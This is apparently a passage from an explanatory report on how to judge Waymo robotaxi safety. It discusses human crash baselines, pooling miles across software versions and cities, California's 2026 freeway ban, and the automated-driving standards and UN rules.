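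The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. Waymo has similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix mainly because the human baselines differ. Against RAND's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would look only 13% lower. That comparison would be unfair because the national figure includes motorways and rural roads, omits unreported injuries and counts injured people instead of vehicles in crashes.

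Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a robotaxi usually crashes with a vehicle outside its own fleet. When two human-driven cars collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so both cars must count as crashed. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers seem about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

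The baseline also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Other criticisms are harder to settle with a calculation:

| Criticism | Waymo's reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars | It measures the change from today's roads. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, injury claims were 90% lower than for cars from 2018 to 2021 | Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so their crash rate is uncertain |
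| Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt | Airbags fire in empty cars too, and those deployments fell as well | Little |
| Driving conditions may differ | Matching locations accounts for many differences | The baseline does not adjust for time of day |
| The company analyses its own data | Crash reports are public, the methods have passed peer review, and anyone can repeat the calculation | Outsiders rely on Waymo for the mileage |
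| A stopped robotaxi can endanger others | Crashes into a stopped Waymo count | A crash between two other cars swerving around it does not |

### Adding miles across updates and cities

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software. Waymo defends pooling them on the grounds that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers often pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. The pooled crash rate measures how the service has performed so far, but it is a poor guide to the newest version. If an update doubled the crash rate over the last tenth of the miles, the overall rate would rise by only 10%.

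A version that runs on the whole fleet for two months, at 17 million miles a month, would have about 23 injury crashes at the current rate. A doubling to 46 would be easy to see. But it would average only 0.4 serious crashes, and even a fivefold increase would produce two. Fleet data can therefore reveal a moderately bad update through the number of injury crashes, but could miss one that makes only rare, severe crashes more likely.

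New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but its total covers only five. In Atlanta, it reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in new places meeting situations that "they have no script to handle". Miles driven in Phoenix should count only partly towards a claim about Atlanta, just as operations at one hospital should count only partly towards a claim about another.

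Miles driven on city streets do not establish safety on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway driving in its other markets too.

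The department acted on repeated dangerous behaviour without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate. That was reasonable, because a car that drives among road workers is dangerous even if it has not yet hit anyone, and regulation is meant to prevent injuries.

### Standards and safety cases

The main technical standards for automated vehicles address different causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. For random hardware faults, its target at the highest safety level is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. Like the targets in IEC 61508, this one does not cover a neural network's mistakes.

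ISO 21448 covers danger that arises when nothing has broken, as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and the vehicle brakes hard. The manufacturer looks for situations that trigger such behaviour, sets an acceptable level of risk and shows that the remaining risk is below it. The manufacturer may set a numerical target and calculate how much test driving to do, but the standard does not set one rate for every vehicle.

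ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI on deriving safety requirements for a model, selecting and checking its training data, and arguing that the evidence is sufficient. It likewise leaves the acceptable error rate to the manufacturer.

UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough for central Phoenix. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, and each has its own evidence. UL 4600 lists hazards and topics that the argument must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims still hold once the vehicle is in use. A manufacturer could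 use a failure rate with a confidence limit as one of these indicators.

### The UN regulation and national practice

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle.

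The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a meeting report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules set no single performance figure.

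Assessors can run their own tests, including simulations and tests outside the vehicle's intended conditions. But statistics play a small role in the working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One European Commission proposal removes references to statistical sample sizes from the guidance on fallback tests, while another encourages manufacturers to explain how they calculated the number of human participants in their tests.

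The same papers list remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address. The regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, which might cover stalled robotaxis, but it does not require anyone to show how quickly remote agents answer when hundreds of cars need help. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

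Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't specify a crash rate, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not show whether a vehicle meets the Act's standard, because the human baseline includes careless and drunk drivers.

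US federal safety standards set no maximum crash rate for driving software. The federal regulator collects crash reports from operators, while states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. California imposed its freeway ban by changing Waymo's state permit.

Regulators have reason to prefer an argued case because a company that needs approval to run driverless vehicles cannot first drive 275 million driverless miles to earn it. A single average would also let good results on ordinary streets offset bad ones near road works.

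A safety case depends on the judgement of the people who write and review it, and two manufacturers' cases may be impossible to compare. Numbers make the argument easier to challenge. If a manufacturer claims that its cars enter closed construction zones less than once in ten million miles, three entries in a million miles are strong evidence against the claim.

### What fleet evidence adds to a laboratory test

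A laboratory test modelled on URLLC would repeat chosen scenes and count the vehicle's errors. A fleet on the road encounters scenes as often as they occur in its cities, so nobody has to estimate their frequencies first. Its crash record also reflects how other drivers respond, whether remote agents answer in time and how well the operator maintains the cars. Because the record includes injuries, an assessor can compare it directly with human driving, which is impossible with an error rate per camera frame.

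Fleets also reveal hazards that the test's designers did not think of. A laboratory test could have shown that Waymo's software handles a dark traffic light without revealing that a citywide power cut would overwhelm the company's agents.

However, the public bears the risk while this evidence accumulates, and the manufacturer may already have replaced the software that produced it. A laboratory can test every new version in the same dangerous scene before release. The manufacturer could use those results to predict the new version's crash rate, then install that version on a small part of the fleet and extend it to more vehicles only if the observed rate agrees with the prediction.
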